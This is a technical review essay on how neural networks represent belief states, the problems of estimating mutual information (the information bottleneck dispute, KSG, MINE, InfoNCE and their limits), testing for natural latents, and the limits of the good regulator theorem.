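Still, the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) that in Mess3, a linear map converts beliefs into next-symbol probabilities and back. Suppose the hidden state stays the same 70% of the time and emits its favoured symbol 60% of the time. If b is the belief in the state that favours A, the chance that the next symbol is A is 0.26 + 0.22b. A transformer's last layer has to produce the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a constant, and the logarithm is nearly linear between 0.26 and 0.48. So with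 these settings, any transformer that predicts well will have something close to the fractal in its last layer.

A second process in the 2024 experiment avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. No single layer of the trained network represented their geometry well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's represented beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains. The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

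### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time. A transformer has no such loop within a layer. Its attention heads combine information from all earlier positions at once, using weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer can do under this constraint. The best it can do with attention alone is to add a separate correction for each symbol:

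belief ≈ starting belief + Σ [P(hidden state now | that symbol alone) − starting belief].

In Mess3, each correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states. With the settings above, x is 0.15 and the factor is 0.55. After a single A, the sum and Bayes' rule both give a belief of 0.6 in the state that favours A. After two As, the sum gives 0.747 and Bayes' rule gives 0.735. After a long run of As, the sum gives 0.926 and Bayes' rule gives 0.818. The sum is higher because it counts each A as fresh evidence, even when the earlier As had already made another A likely.

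The sums therefore form a different fractal from the correct beliefs, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that fractal in the network just after the attention step. The next step, which works on each position separately, transforms it into the correct one. The attention weights also fell off with distance at about the rate the formula predicted.

If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. A single attention head can't produce this alternation, and networks with one head made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. Predicting these details is far more specific than predicting a good linear fit. The predictions cover small networks trained on one family of processes, and the match worsens when the hidden states favour their symbols more strongly.

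The experiment also clarifies that the one-layer network "updates" its belief by computing a new one at every position from all the symbols so far, rather than by revising the previous one.

### How many dimensions a belief needs

A belief over n hidden states needs n − 1 dimensions. Some processes have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states but can still be predicted from a few numbers. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two such processes. A single quantum bit can generate the first, Bloch Walk. No finite quantum system can generate the second, Moon, but a more general three-dimensional model can.

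The trained networks represented the small models. Similarities between beliefs in the networks matched those in the smallest model with an R² of at least 0.99. For a classical approximation that used only the last three symbols, the R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. Untrained networks fitted the correct geometry poorly. Four architectures gave similar results, which is relevant to whether different networks converge on similar representations.

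The network does ordinary arithmetic and involves no quantum effects. A classical model with finitely many hidden states has to describe every belief as a mixture of those states, but a network can represent a belief as any point in a space of real numbers. The probability of every future sequence is a linear function of three numbers, and the network learned coordinates equivalent to them. The relevant size of a process is therefore the number of dimensions its predictions span, which can be much smaller than the number of hidden states a classical model needs.

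The possible reduction in dimensions is much larger when several independent processes are combined. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and merged their five outputs into one of 432 symbols, whose labels did not show that they had parts. A joint belief about all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the space.

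Shai and colleagues then replaced some symbols with random ones. If an observer doesn't know which symbols are genuine, its beliefs about the five parts depend on each other, so tracking each part separately loses information. The networks' activations still came to occupy about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With enough noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, which recovered the lost accuracy. The tendency to represent the parts separately therefore does not come only from the pressure to predict accurately. Recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, showed the same tendency less consistently.

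Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the result to agents that react to each other. They proved that if an observer sees everything two agents do and starts with independent beliefs about them, the beliefs stay independent. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a ring. With five, joint beliefs would have needed 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, but the network needed only about as many dimensions as five separate beliefs would.

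Hiding one agent's actions can make the problem harder. In a system of two agents, it raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22, and the networks' representations grew as well. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a loop. They leave open which division a network will use when the same data allow more than one.

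### Whether the network uses the beliefs

The correct belief is a function of the symbols, which are all in the network's input, so finding information about the belief somewhere in the activity would not be surprising. Estimating that information in bits would not distinguish a legible belief from a scrambled one. A perfect predictor must also distinguish pasts whose futures differ, so if it is a recurrent network, its current state must determine the causal state. The argument is weaker for a transformer, because later positions can attend to the original symbols.

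The result is informative because a linear map is enough to recover the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a network with hand-set weights that predicts the two-bits-and-comparison process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore finds one of several possible solutions, and the theory of optimal prediction does not explain why it finds the linear one.

A good linear fit doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the belief. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues took the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief about one agent and replaced its contents with a belief from another sequence. The predictions changed almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, with the edit closing about 98% of the gap, measured in KL divergence, between no effect and the correct effect. Partially replacing the belief gave intermediate predictions. The same method did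 not steer predictions well for some other processes.

This is good evidence that the output depends on the encoded belief. But the test measured only the next symbol, so for processes like Mess3 it can't distinguish editing a belief from editing a prediction. A sharper test would swap two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol and check the predictions further ahead. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard. A proposed set of internal states must also reproduce the transitions between states on new data, and editing a state must have effects specific to that state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares how well one can read a belief from a subspace with how much patching that subspace changes the output.

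### Tests on large language models

All the networks discussed so far were trained on the process under study. Balcells and colleagues instead gave ordinary language models 20,000 letters from an unfamiliar process, with no further training. They tested six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on 40 hidden Markov models from four families, three of which they designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

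Linear maps fitted to the later positions recovered the correct beliefs, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. R² was extremely low for shuffled and random beliefs. The beliefs were also easier to recover than next-symbol predictions alone would explain, by about as much as the theory predicts for each process, including Mess3, where it predicts no difference and there was none. Edits that kept the correct belief left the predictions roughly as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

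These results don't mean that the models were perfect Bayesian observers. In a typical case, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues accept that a model could reach this accuracy without computing a belief. They also chose processes that the models could predict well. The experiment shows that the geometry appears in large models when prediction succeeds, but gives little idea of how often that happens.

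The text was also artificial. In ordinary language nobody knows the hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) still looked for belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B, by grouping features extracted by a sparse autoencoder and searching for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional version of one. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature, for at least some of the samples. None of three comparison groups, made from random features, passed this test.

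Only one of the five groups also responded well when Levinson pushed the activity towards a chosen corner. Its corners seemed to represent first, second and third person, though an independent model could not recognize the second-person corner even in unedited text. The group scored 0.419 for steering, while the random groups scored up to 0.358. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from artificial processes.

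### Causal states and natural latents

Let the two observables be the past and the future. The causal state is then an exact mediator, because the past and the future are independent once you know it. It is also a function of the past, so it is an exact natural latent if the future determines it too. Shalizi and Crutchfield give the size of the remaining error:

H(causal state | future) = statistical complexity − I(past; future).

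The process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit has zero error. Three symbols from either side are enough to locate the present in the cycle, so the causal state is a natural latent with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

In a process where each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, the last bit of the past and the first bit of the future form the same noisy bit pair as before. The causal state is Alice's latent, with an error of 0.469 bits, while Bob's latent is what someone would need to reconstruct the past. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes a reverse ε-machine for this backward task.

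In general, the past and future have an exact natural latent only if the causal state is itself a natural latent. A natural latent is a function of the past and a sufficient statistic for the future, so it determines the causal state. The causal state is a mediator, so it determines every redund, including the natural latent. Each determines the other, so they are the same up to relabelling.

Mess3 is an extreme case of the difference. Its hidden state mediates between past and future, so they share at most 1.585 bits. But the process has infinitely many causal states, with infinite entropy, because every additional symbol from the distant past changes the exact belief slightly. The redundancy error is therefore infinite, and the fractal in the network's activity represents a summary that is far from a natural latent under Wentworth and Lorell's definition. A belief rounded to a few digits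 would predict almost as well, and a network with finite precision can store only a rounded belief.

Causal states don't need redundancy to be unique because every summary must be a function of the past, which rules out Bob's latent. Any two minds that observe the same stream of symbols and predict its whole future perfectly from its past can therefore work out the same causal states, even if each also remembers other things.

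## Estimating mutual information in neural networks: the information bottleneck dispute

The belief experiments relied mostly on linear probes, so they rarely required estimates of information in bits. Testing whether a network's concepts are natural latents would require such estimates, because mediation and redundancy errors are measured in bits. Researchers who tried to measure information inside neural networks disagreed for several years about what they had measured.

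### Fitting and compression

In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, an approximate version of the minimal sufficient statistic. Given an input X and a label Y to predict, you choose a representation T of X that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The objective penalizes each bit T keeps about the input and rewards each bit it keeps about the label, and β sets their relative weight.

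In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked these two quantities for each layer of small networks during training. The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and learned to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. Nearly all the neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins and calculated the information from the binned outputs. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

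Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training had a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the network using small random samples of the data. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks do well on new data. If they were right, ordinary training would push networks towards the same minimal summary of the input for a given label, which would support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

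Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an updated version of a 2018 paper). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

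A single neuron is enough to explain how the activation function affects binned information. Suppose the neuron computes tanh(wx), where x is normally distributed, and we sort the output into 30 bins. With a weight w of 0.1, the binned output contains 2.6 bits about x, and with a weight of 1 it contains 4.9. At a weight of 10, most outputs are close to −1 or 1, so the information drops to 2.0 bits. At 100 it is 1.15 bits, little more than the one bit needed for the sign of x. Weights tend to grow during training, so a tanh neuron first gains binned information and then loses it. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit on its output, so its positive values keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

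Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalize. Training on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, gave much the same compression. Some networks generalized well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting. In a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, information about the useless inputs eventually fell, but this happened while the network was still learning from the useful ones. Total information about the input showed no compression phase.

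### What the binned curves measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information in these networks could not have changed during training. Without noise, a layer's output T is a function of the input X. If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite. If the input takes 4,096 equally likely values, a tanh network almost always gives each one a different output, though the outputs may differ only in the tenth decimal place, so I(X;T) is exactly 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When they made the bins smaller, the measured curves flattened towards 12 bits.

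The binned information falls when many inputs land in the same bins, so it measures how tightly a layer clusters its inputs. To study clustering with a quantity that can change, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each hidden neuron's output. This barely affected performance. An MNIST network made about 50 errors with or without the noise. They then built an estimator with a proven error bound for such networks. The bound required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results.

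In the noisy tanh network, information fell as inputs from the same class moved together. Constraining the weights so that the neurons did not saturate eliminated this compression and slightly raised test accuracy, from 97% to 98%. In the unconstrained network, the error on new data began to rise late in training while compression continued. Even a linear network could compress, by projecting its inputs into a few clusters.

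So the literal claim is false, because these deterministic networks don't lose mutual information with their inputs. Clustering does happen in many networks, but these experiments give little reason to think it causes good generalization. Reports of compression still vary with the method. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) used a different approximation and found both phases in a deeper ReLU network trained on MNIST. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that the choice of bins can determine whether the results support the theory.

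A claim about compression therefore has to specify a precision or noise level, and it is hard to choose one neutrally. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalize identically, but contain different amounts of information about the input when the same noise is added to their internal activity.

### Four estimators and what they assume

Even when the mutual information is finite and well defined, one usually has only samples to estimate it from. Binning replaces each probability in the definition with a count. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that the result converges to the right answer if the sample grows first and the bins shrink afterwards. With a fixed sample, small bins contain too few points and chance patterns look like dependence. For two independent variables with a and b bins, the average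 estimate from N samples is about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With ten bins each and 1,000 samples, that is 0.058 bits, though the true value is zero.

Kraskov and colleagues proposed a method without fixed bins, usually called KSG after their initials. For each data point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting the distance between two points as the larger of their distances in X and in Y. Then count how many other points lie within that distance in X alone, n(X), and in Y alone, n(Y). The estimate, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is

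ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n(X) + 1) + ψ(n(Y) + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 1,000 points and k = 5, a point with about 67 others within range in each variable contributes almost nothing. If only 20 are within range in each, it contributes 3.4 bits, because a point's neighbours in X are then much more likely than chance to be its neighbours in Y.

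KSG assumes that the probability density is roughly constant over each small neighbourhood. Its average error was zero for every pair of independent variables that Kraskov and colleagues tried, though they could not prove that this always holds. Gao, Oh and Viswanath later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. But in hundreds of dimensions even the nearest neighbour is usually far away, so the assumption fails.

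MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a neural network called a critic to give a score T(x,y) to each pair. It uses the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs),

where a shuffled pair combines an x and a y from different samples. The two sides are equal for the best possible critic, so MINE assumes that training gets close to it. It also assumes that the sample averages are close to the true ones, which can fail badly. Suppose Y is an exact copy of a random 100-bit string X. A shuffled pair matches only once in 2^100 draws, but with the best critic these matches supply essentially all of the second average. No real sample contains one, so the critic can lower its score for mismatched pairs indefinitely, and the estimate grows without limit. SMILE, a variant of MINE, restricts the scores to a fixed range in the second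 average.

InfoNCE turns the task into a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K pairs, the critic has to pick out the true partner of each x among all K values of y. The estimate is the average of

log₂ [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ].

The true partner is one of the K terms in the sum, so the ratio is at most K and the estimate is at most log₂ K. With a batch of 1,024 samples, the estimate can't exceed 10 bits, however much information the variables share. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compares several such estimators. When the mutual information is large and the batch is small, InfoNCE estimates vary little but are far too low, whereas those from an unbiased alternative vary widely.

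### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

One might hope for a cleverer method without a ceiling. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can provide large guaranteed lower bounds without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method outputs a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability 99%. Then on N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, its output is at most

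2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. A million samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 10^14 samples.

To see why, take a distribution with an enormous number of outcomes and replace the rare ones with a pool of equally likely outcomes, a fixed multiple of N² in number. In a sample of size N, no rare outcome is likely to appear twice under either distribution, so the sample does not reveal which of the two it came from. But the second distribution has an entropy of at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that is safe for the second distribution must therefore give a small number for the first. (McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.)

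The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Someone who knows that the variables are normally distributed can calculate the information from their correlations. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies with predictive models and subtracting. The difference can be a large, realistic estimate, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Changing the measure of dependence also helps. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to other f-divergences, where the ceiling becomes the largest value that variables with a limited number of outcomes can reach. For total variation with M outcomes, that value is 1 − 1/M, which is close to the maximum of 1 unless M is small.

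### Benchmarks and methods since 2024

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as MINE and InfoNCE, and generative models on data whose mutual information is known. They found "no universal winner". KSG, a nearest-neighbour method and one of the least compute-intensive estimators, did best in low dimensions. Generative estimators did better with many dimensions and large amounts of information but needed more data. On 64-dimensional normal variables, one of them recovered about 78% of the true information. When each coordinate was transformed to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the same estimator recovered only 39%.

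Some errors come from the problem itself. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 9.5 bits, but changing the correlation by one part in a million changes this figure greatly. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can introduce an error of about one part in a million in the correlation.

Compressing the data first often makes estimates of mutual information much more accurate. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) trained a network to summarize each variable in a few numbers, then applied a nearest-neighbour estimator to the summaries. This worked for variables with more than 1,000 dimensions, provided that the dependence between them involved only a few dimensions. Foresti and colleagues saw a similar benefit with pairs of photographs that shared only their class. MINE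 and InfoNCE failed on the raw images, but after a network had reduced each image to 16 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE had errors of at most about 0.04 bits, and KSG had errors of at most about 0.015 bits.

The ceiling on InfoNCE can also be avoided in practice. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested a modified version, InfoNCE-anchor, on normal variables, digits and film reviews sharing 2 to 10 bits. Its estimates were the closest to the true values across all three with a batch size of 64, which would limit ordinary InfoNCE to 6 bits.

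A researcher with real data doesn't know the true mutual information, so they need a way to tell when to trust an estimate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) proposes a protocol for this. The researcher stops training the critic when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and uses the estimate on the training data at that point. They increase the size of the critic's internal summaries until the estimate stops rising. They then divide the data into one part, two parts and so on up to ten, and plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend it back to zero parts, which represents unlimited data. If the points don't, they report that the estimation failed.

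In one test, two 500-dimensional variables generated from ten hidden variables shared 4 bits, and the protocol gave nearly the right answer from 256 samples. But when the 4 bits were spread across 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimates remained far too low even with around 100,000 samples. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digits that shared only their class, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32. A straight line does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because a critic that is too simple can produce a straight line while missing part of the dependence.

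### Testing for natural latents in data

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two halves of an image, and Λ is a feature of a network's activity that might be a natural latent between them. The error in both conditions must be small, so a researcher needs upper bounds on H(Λ|X₁), H(Λ|X₂) and I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The redundancy error, H(Λ|X₁), is fairly easy to bound from above if Λ takes finitely many values. One can train a model to predict Λ from X₁ and measure its average log loss on new data, which is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct value. This loss equals H(Λ|X₁) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, so apart from sampling error it can only overstate the redundancy error. A loss of 0.1 bits is good evidence that the redundancy error is at most about 0.1 bits, even if the model is poor.

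Mediation is much harder. The error is a difference,

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = H(X₁|Λ) − H(X₁|X₂,Λ),

and an upper bound on it requires a lower bound on the second entropy. A trained model gives only an upper bound, because a better model might always find a use for X₂ that the first one missed. The critic methods have the same problem, since in principle they give lower bounds on dependence. Compressing X₁ and X₂ first doesn't help, because it can only remove dependence between them. A low estimate may mean that the variables are nearly independent given Λ or that the method failed to find their dependence.

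Mutual information cannot be reliably estimated from a limited number of samples without assumptions about the distribution. Let X₁ be a random 100-bit string, and let X₂ be the same string scrambled by a fixed, unknown rule that gives each string a different random-looking partner. A million samples would almost certainly contain no repeated string, so they would look like samples of two unrelated strings. A constant would therefore appear to be a perfect natural latent, although its mediation error is 100 bits. The actual natural latent is the whole string.

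One can still test mediation under stated assumptions. The first step is to fix the precision of Λ, because an unrounded activation brings back the infinities of the bottleneck dispute, and to repeat the analysis at several precisions. The second is to try the method on two synthetic datasets with the same number of samples and dimensions as the real data. Λ should mediate exactly in one, and the other should have a leftover dependence of the size one wants to rule out. If the method can't tell the two apart, a low estimate on the real data is weak evidence of mediation.

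The next step is to estimate the error on the real data at several sample sizes. If the estimate keeps changing as the sample grows, the sample is too small or the method is unsuitable. The last step is to compare the result with the estimate from shuffled data. X₂ should be shuffled only among samples with the same value of Λ, because shuffling it across the whole dataset would also destroy the dependence that Λ explains.

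For example, suppose that X₁, X₂ and Λ each take ten values, with all combinations about equally common, and that there are 10,000 samples. Even if Λ mediates perfectly, counting gives an estimated mediation error of about 0.058 bits. The shuffled versions give about the same estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A real dependence of 0.01 bits would raise the estimate to about 0.068, which is enough to notice. The sample is large enough to learn the whole distribution, so one can reasonably claim that the mediation error is below a few hundredths of a bit.

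The number of samples needed quickly becomes impractical. If X₁ and X₂ each consist of ten yes-or-no features, keeping the chance error at 0.058 bits takes about 130 million samples. Estimates for larger or continuous variables have to assume some smoothness or low-dimensional structure. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables with Nearest Neighbors* (2019) extends the nearest-neighbour approach to conditional mutual information, including when some variables are discrete and others continuous. Its estimates are useful for comparing candidate latents, but an estimate near zero does not prove independence.

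### Information that a limited decoder can use

Another option is to measure only the information that a particular kind of decoder can use. Choose a family of decoders, such as all linear ones or all networks of a certain size. The usable information that X provides about Y is

(lowest log loss without X) − (lowest log loss with X),

where each term is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can achieve. With no restriction on the decoders, this is the ordinary mutual information.

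Suppose X consists of two fair bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information is one bit, but a linear decoder can do no better than guess, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding a third input that records whether the two bits differ raises the linearly usable information to one bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, though by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. The linear probes for beliefs in transformers test for linearly usable information, which depends on how the network encodes it.

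Usable information makes mediation easier to test. Mediation holds if no decoder in the family predicts X₁ better from Λ and X₂ together than the best decoder does from Λ alone. For a simple family such as linear decoders, a researcher can usually find something close to the best decoder and check it on new data. The scrambled strings would pass this test, and they are unrelated for a mind limited to such decoders.

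But the natural latent theorems don't automatically apply to latents that pass. The proof that a mediator determines every redund switches between how much X₁ reveals about R and how much R reveals about X₁. These amounts are equal for mutual information, but usable information can differ greatly between the two directions. For example, it is easy to predict the product of two large primes from the primes, but the product may be of almost no practical use for predicting the primes.

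## The good regulator theorem: what it says and what its title claims

Measuring information inside a system is difficult, so it would help to know in advance what a successful system must contain. The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who designs a regulator, such as one that directs traffic around an airport, must build a model of what it regulates. They also concluded that there was no longer any question about whether the brain models its environment.

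Researchers still cite the title as if it were the result, although the proof supports a much weaker claim. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the theorem as the claim that any organism capable of adaptive control must have or embody a model of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies it to thermostats, which on this reading contain a model of room temperature.

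### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. The probabilities of the states are fixed. A regulator is a rule P(R|S) that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is optimal if it minimizes the entropy H(Z). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators have R = h(S) for some function h.

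To prove it, suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of these outcomes, with p₁ at least as large as p₂. Now change the rule so that in state s it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less, which moves a probability δ from z₂ to z₁. The entropy then changes at the rate

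log₂((p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)),

which is negative for any positive δ. The original rule was therefore not optimal. So an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state, though several actions may lead to that outcome. Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex to choose among those actions at random. Once the regulator settles on one of them in each state, R is a function of S.

For example, suppose a room has four possible settings, and that cold, mild and hot days are equally likely.

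| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | comfortable | hot | hot |
| Nothing | cold | comfortable | hot |
| Fan | cold | comfortable | comfortable |
| Furnace at full power | hot | hot | hot |

A regulator uses the fan on mild and hot days, and on cold days it tosses a coin to decide whether to use the heater or do nothing. The room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always uses the heater on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. On mild days it could toss a coin to decide between the fan and doing nothing without affecting the outcome, but the simplicity condition excludes this kind of randomness.

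### How the theorem falls short of its title

The word "every" in the title is wrong even by Conant and Ashby's own account. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex.

The word "model" is a bigger problem, because here it means only that the action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby say in their abstract that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, but the function can discard most of the differences between states. In the table, the best regulator uses the fan on both mild and hot days. The furnace regulator always produces the same outcome, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Its action doesn't depend on the weather, but it still counts as a model of the weather by this definition.

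The furnace also shows that low entropy does not make an outcome good. Conant and Ashby start with a set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit a pheasant, but then define success as low entropy. Alfred Harwood, who wrote a step-by-step explanation of the theorem, argues in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that low entropy is still of interest. A thermostat could average 25 °C by spreading the temperature evenly between −25 °C and 75 °C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow range. Low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, but it isn't enough.

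Finally, the proof gives the regulator full access to S. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out that a regulator that just copies S would count as a model of it. He suggests giving the regulator a different input, X, from which S can be computed. The proof still holds, and the output of the simplest optimal regulator then depends on X only through S, though the regulator need not compute S as a separate step.

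### The thermostat objection

An ordinary thermostat reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off, without any information about the weather or the insulation. A commenter on Harwood's post objected that a thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything", and that the theorem does not cover it. In Conant and Ashby's setup, the regulator receives information from the disturbance, whereas a thermostat responds to the outcome it controls.

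Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause before the error occurs. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but its skin also senses cold air, and the body can respond before the blood cools. They consider the first kind inferior because it can't act until an error has occurred, so the entropy of the outcome can't reach zero. They concentrate on the second kind, although they maintain that the theorem applies to both.

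One reply to the objection is to divide time into steps, with S as the current temperature, R as the heater setting and Z as the temperature a moment later. The thermostat then fits the setup, and R is a function of S, such as "on below 20 °C, otherwise off". But the thermostat qualifies as a model just by turning a temperature reading into an on-or-off decision.

Another reply is that the model is implicit in the design. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* allows that an organism's body or behaviour can embody a model without representing it separately. A thermostat turns the heater on when the reading is low, which reflects a fact about heaters. But it was the engineers who knew this fact, and no part of the thermostat predicts anything. If this is enough for a model, "contains a model" means little more than "responds appropriately".

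Control theory has a more rigorous result for feedback, the internal model principle. Harwood warns in *The Internal Model Principle* that every word of the principle's usual statement needs a footnote. In the linear case, if a controller drives the error to exactly zero for a whole class of disturbances, and still does so when the system it controls changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The principle does not apply to a thermostat that only switches a heater on and off, because it never holds the error at exactly zero.

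Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define the kind of model involved. For a system without inputs, it is a map μ from the system's states onto the model's states such that

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

You get the same answer whether you let the system take a step and then translate, or translate first and let the model take the step. This condition is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns how the system changes. It still allows trivial cases, since a part of a system that never interacts with the rest counts as a model of the whole. Baltieri and colleagues also find one of the principle's standard assumptions hard to motivate.

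### Regulators that must remember

Wentworth's first repair is to replace low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal. Suppose the regulator has an input X that gives only partial information about S. The expected utility of each action then depends on X only through the posterior P(S|X), the probabilities of the states given the input. If two inputs give the same posterior, the decision problem is the same, so a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way, which makes its action a function of the posterior.

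Wentworth was not sure this would also hold for entropy, because decisions about different inputs affect each other when entropy is the measure. In the table, a regulator could make every cold day comfortable and every other day hot. The outcome would be certain for each kind of day, but its entropy across all days would be 0.92 bits.

Harwood proved that the result does hold for entropy, even when chance also affects the outcome. Suppose that on some input x a regulator takes r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With everything else fixed, the distribution of Z is a mixture of A, its distribution when q = 1, and B, its distribution when q = 0. As in the proof about causal states, a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its parts have on average. So always taking one of the two actions gives lower entropy than mixing them, unless A and B are the same and the randomness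 is unnecessary. If two inputs give the same posterior but lead to different actions, you can treat them as one input on which the regulator randomizes, and the same argument applies.

Harwood stresses that these theorems show only that the regulator behaves as if it calculates the posterior, and don't otherwise constrain its internal structure. To draw a conclusion about that structure, Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary M(X). It then loses access to X and receives a second input Y, which determines the task. Its action depends only on M(X) and Y.

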